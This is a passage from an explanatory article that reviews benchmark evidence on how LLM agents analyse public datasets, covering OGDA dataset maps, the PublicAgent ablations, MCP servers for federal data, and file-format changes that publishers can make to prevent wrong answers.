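Giving the plain agent the map raised its score by only 4.5 points. The other 12 points came from switching to OGDA's own agent, which has to consult the map. The two agents may differ in other ways, so this requirement may not explain all 12 points. But the result suggests that good documentation helps much less if the agent can ignore it.

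The content of the map also matters. On DiscoveryBench, a map with only column names and basic types scored 11.6, about the same as the plain agent's 11.7, while the full map scored 17.1. This fits the DataGovBench result, where a list of columns added nothing.

For example, in one KramaBench task the checks caught an incomplete description of a spreadsheet. The task was to find the amount of calcium at the point in a sediment core where a measure of dust was lowest, using a wet-dry index to break ties. The spreadsheet has several tables side by side, so four columns have the same heading, "Age_ky". The pandas library automatically renames repeated headings, and the model preparing the map described only one age column. The verifier read the original headings, rejected the description and found the extra columns, and the harness stored this as a lesson.

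When the agent later worked on the task, it mistook one of the age columns for the wet-dry index and got 197,141 parts per million. It then noticed the mistake and corrected its answer to 207,879. The agent had also printed the headings itself, so the lesson may not have led to the correction.

Switching to a better model can help more than adding a map. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4% on KramaBench as a plain agent, well above any OGDA result. Zhang and colleagues did not test OGDA with a model that strong. Such a model might gain less from OGDA because it makes fewer mistakes without it.

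### Specialised agents

In PublicAgent, an orchestrator passes results between four specialised agents. The one that clarifies the question might, for example, propose "individuals aged 18 and older" for "adults". When Montazeri and colleagues removed an agent, they left its work to the orchestrator. This table shows how often, on the 50 test questions, the language model acting as judge preferred the full system's report to one produced without the analysis agent, with ties counted as half:

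| Model | More consistent | More complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 96% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 82% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 88% |

The 42% for GPT-4o mini is below 50%, so the judge preferred the reduced system's report more often. The analysis agent therefore brought no measurable gain in consistency for that model, although Montazeri and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign that the model depends on the agent to get its facts right. Because the judge had no answer key, none of these figures show that the full system was more accurate.

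The comparison may not isolate the effect of specialisation. In PublicAgent, only the analysis agent has a tool for running code. If the orchestrator did not receive that tool when it took over, the test mainly shows that an agent needs to run code to analyse data. A fairer test would give a single agent all of PublicAgent's tools and score both systems against an answer key.

GPT-5.5 gained about 45 points on KramaBench in Sourati and colleagues' harness, which has a planner and a verifier. This is stronger evidence because the benchmark has an answer key. But much of the gain probably came from making the model open the data at all, so a model that already does so would have less to gain.

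### What publishers can do

Publishers can't choose a user's model or harness, but they can make their data easier to fetch and harder to misread. The best evidence so far concerns fetching. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, tested the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and software. The US Digital Corps, a government technology fellowship, published the study in May 2026. To use MCP, a publisher sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the tools the model can use and the inputs each one needs.

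Suppose a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model calls the tool for CDC PLACES, a federal dataset of local health statistics, and supplies the year, the code for dental visits and the geographic level. The server turns these into a correctly written request and returns the figures, so the model doesn't have to navigate a website or write the request itself.

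Without the servers, ChatGPT and Gemini got 2.1% of the PLACES questions right and none of the federal spending questions. Better prompts raised ChatGPT's accuracy only to 4.2%. With the servers, accuracy was 95% across both datasets.

This comparison makes the servers' effect look more certain than it is, because Mendoza and colleagues tested them with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their summary also gives a smaller improvement, from 18% to 95%. But another part of the pilot supports their explanation. When they gave the models simulated responses from the data service, the models picked out the right figure almost every time, even though they could not obtain the data themselves.

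The questions had specific answers that the model could look up. A server of this kind would help less with questions that require the agent to filter and combine many rows, because errors in filtering and combining happen after the data arrives.

Publishers also can't assume that a model will use the guidance on a server. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) tested 24 models on one server and found that they tended to call a search tool even when the server's instructions already contained the data. An instruction that fixed this for one model made another fail, so publishers should test a server with several models, including weak ones.

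There is much more advice on improving metadata than evidence of how well it works. *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, May 2025) advises US agencies to describe every variable and to return units, definitions and update times with the figures. It presents this as a proposal to test, and asks agencies to measure how accurately AI systems answer questions before and after the changes.

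Public datasets need better documentation. DataGovBench excluded 30% of its candidate questions because documentation was missing or insufficient. Misunderstood documentation caused only 3.9% of Gemini's errors on the remaining questions, but this is weak evidence about errors on poorly documented files.

Publishers could also remove some traps from the files themselves. In the county vaccination example, three simple changes would each prevent one of the wrong answers:

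| Change to the file | Wrong answer it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put the total rows in a separate file | 8,400 |
| Write dates as 2025-04-03 | 2,800 |
| Write numbers without commas | 1,850 |

The changes work best together. Removing only the commas would change the result from 1,850 to 8,400, which is still wrong because that code also adds the total rows. If the totals have to stay in the same file, the publisher could mark them in a separate column, but the agent would still have to notice and use the column. The OGDA results suggest agents often fail to use such optional information.

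No published test seems to have measured the effect of these changes, but the DataGovBench errors give a rough upper limit. Missed filters and conversion errors made up 55.6% of Gemini's wrong answers. If cleaner files had prevented all of them, its accuracy on individual questions would have risen from 50% to about 78%. The real gain would be smaller, because many missed filters don't involve total rows and some answers may contain a second mistake. An agency could measure the gain by publishing a cleaned copy of one file and asking agents the same questions about both versions.
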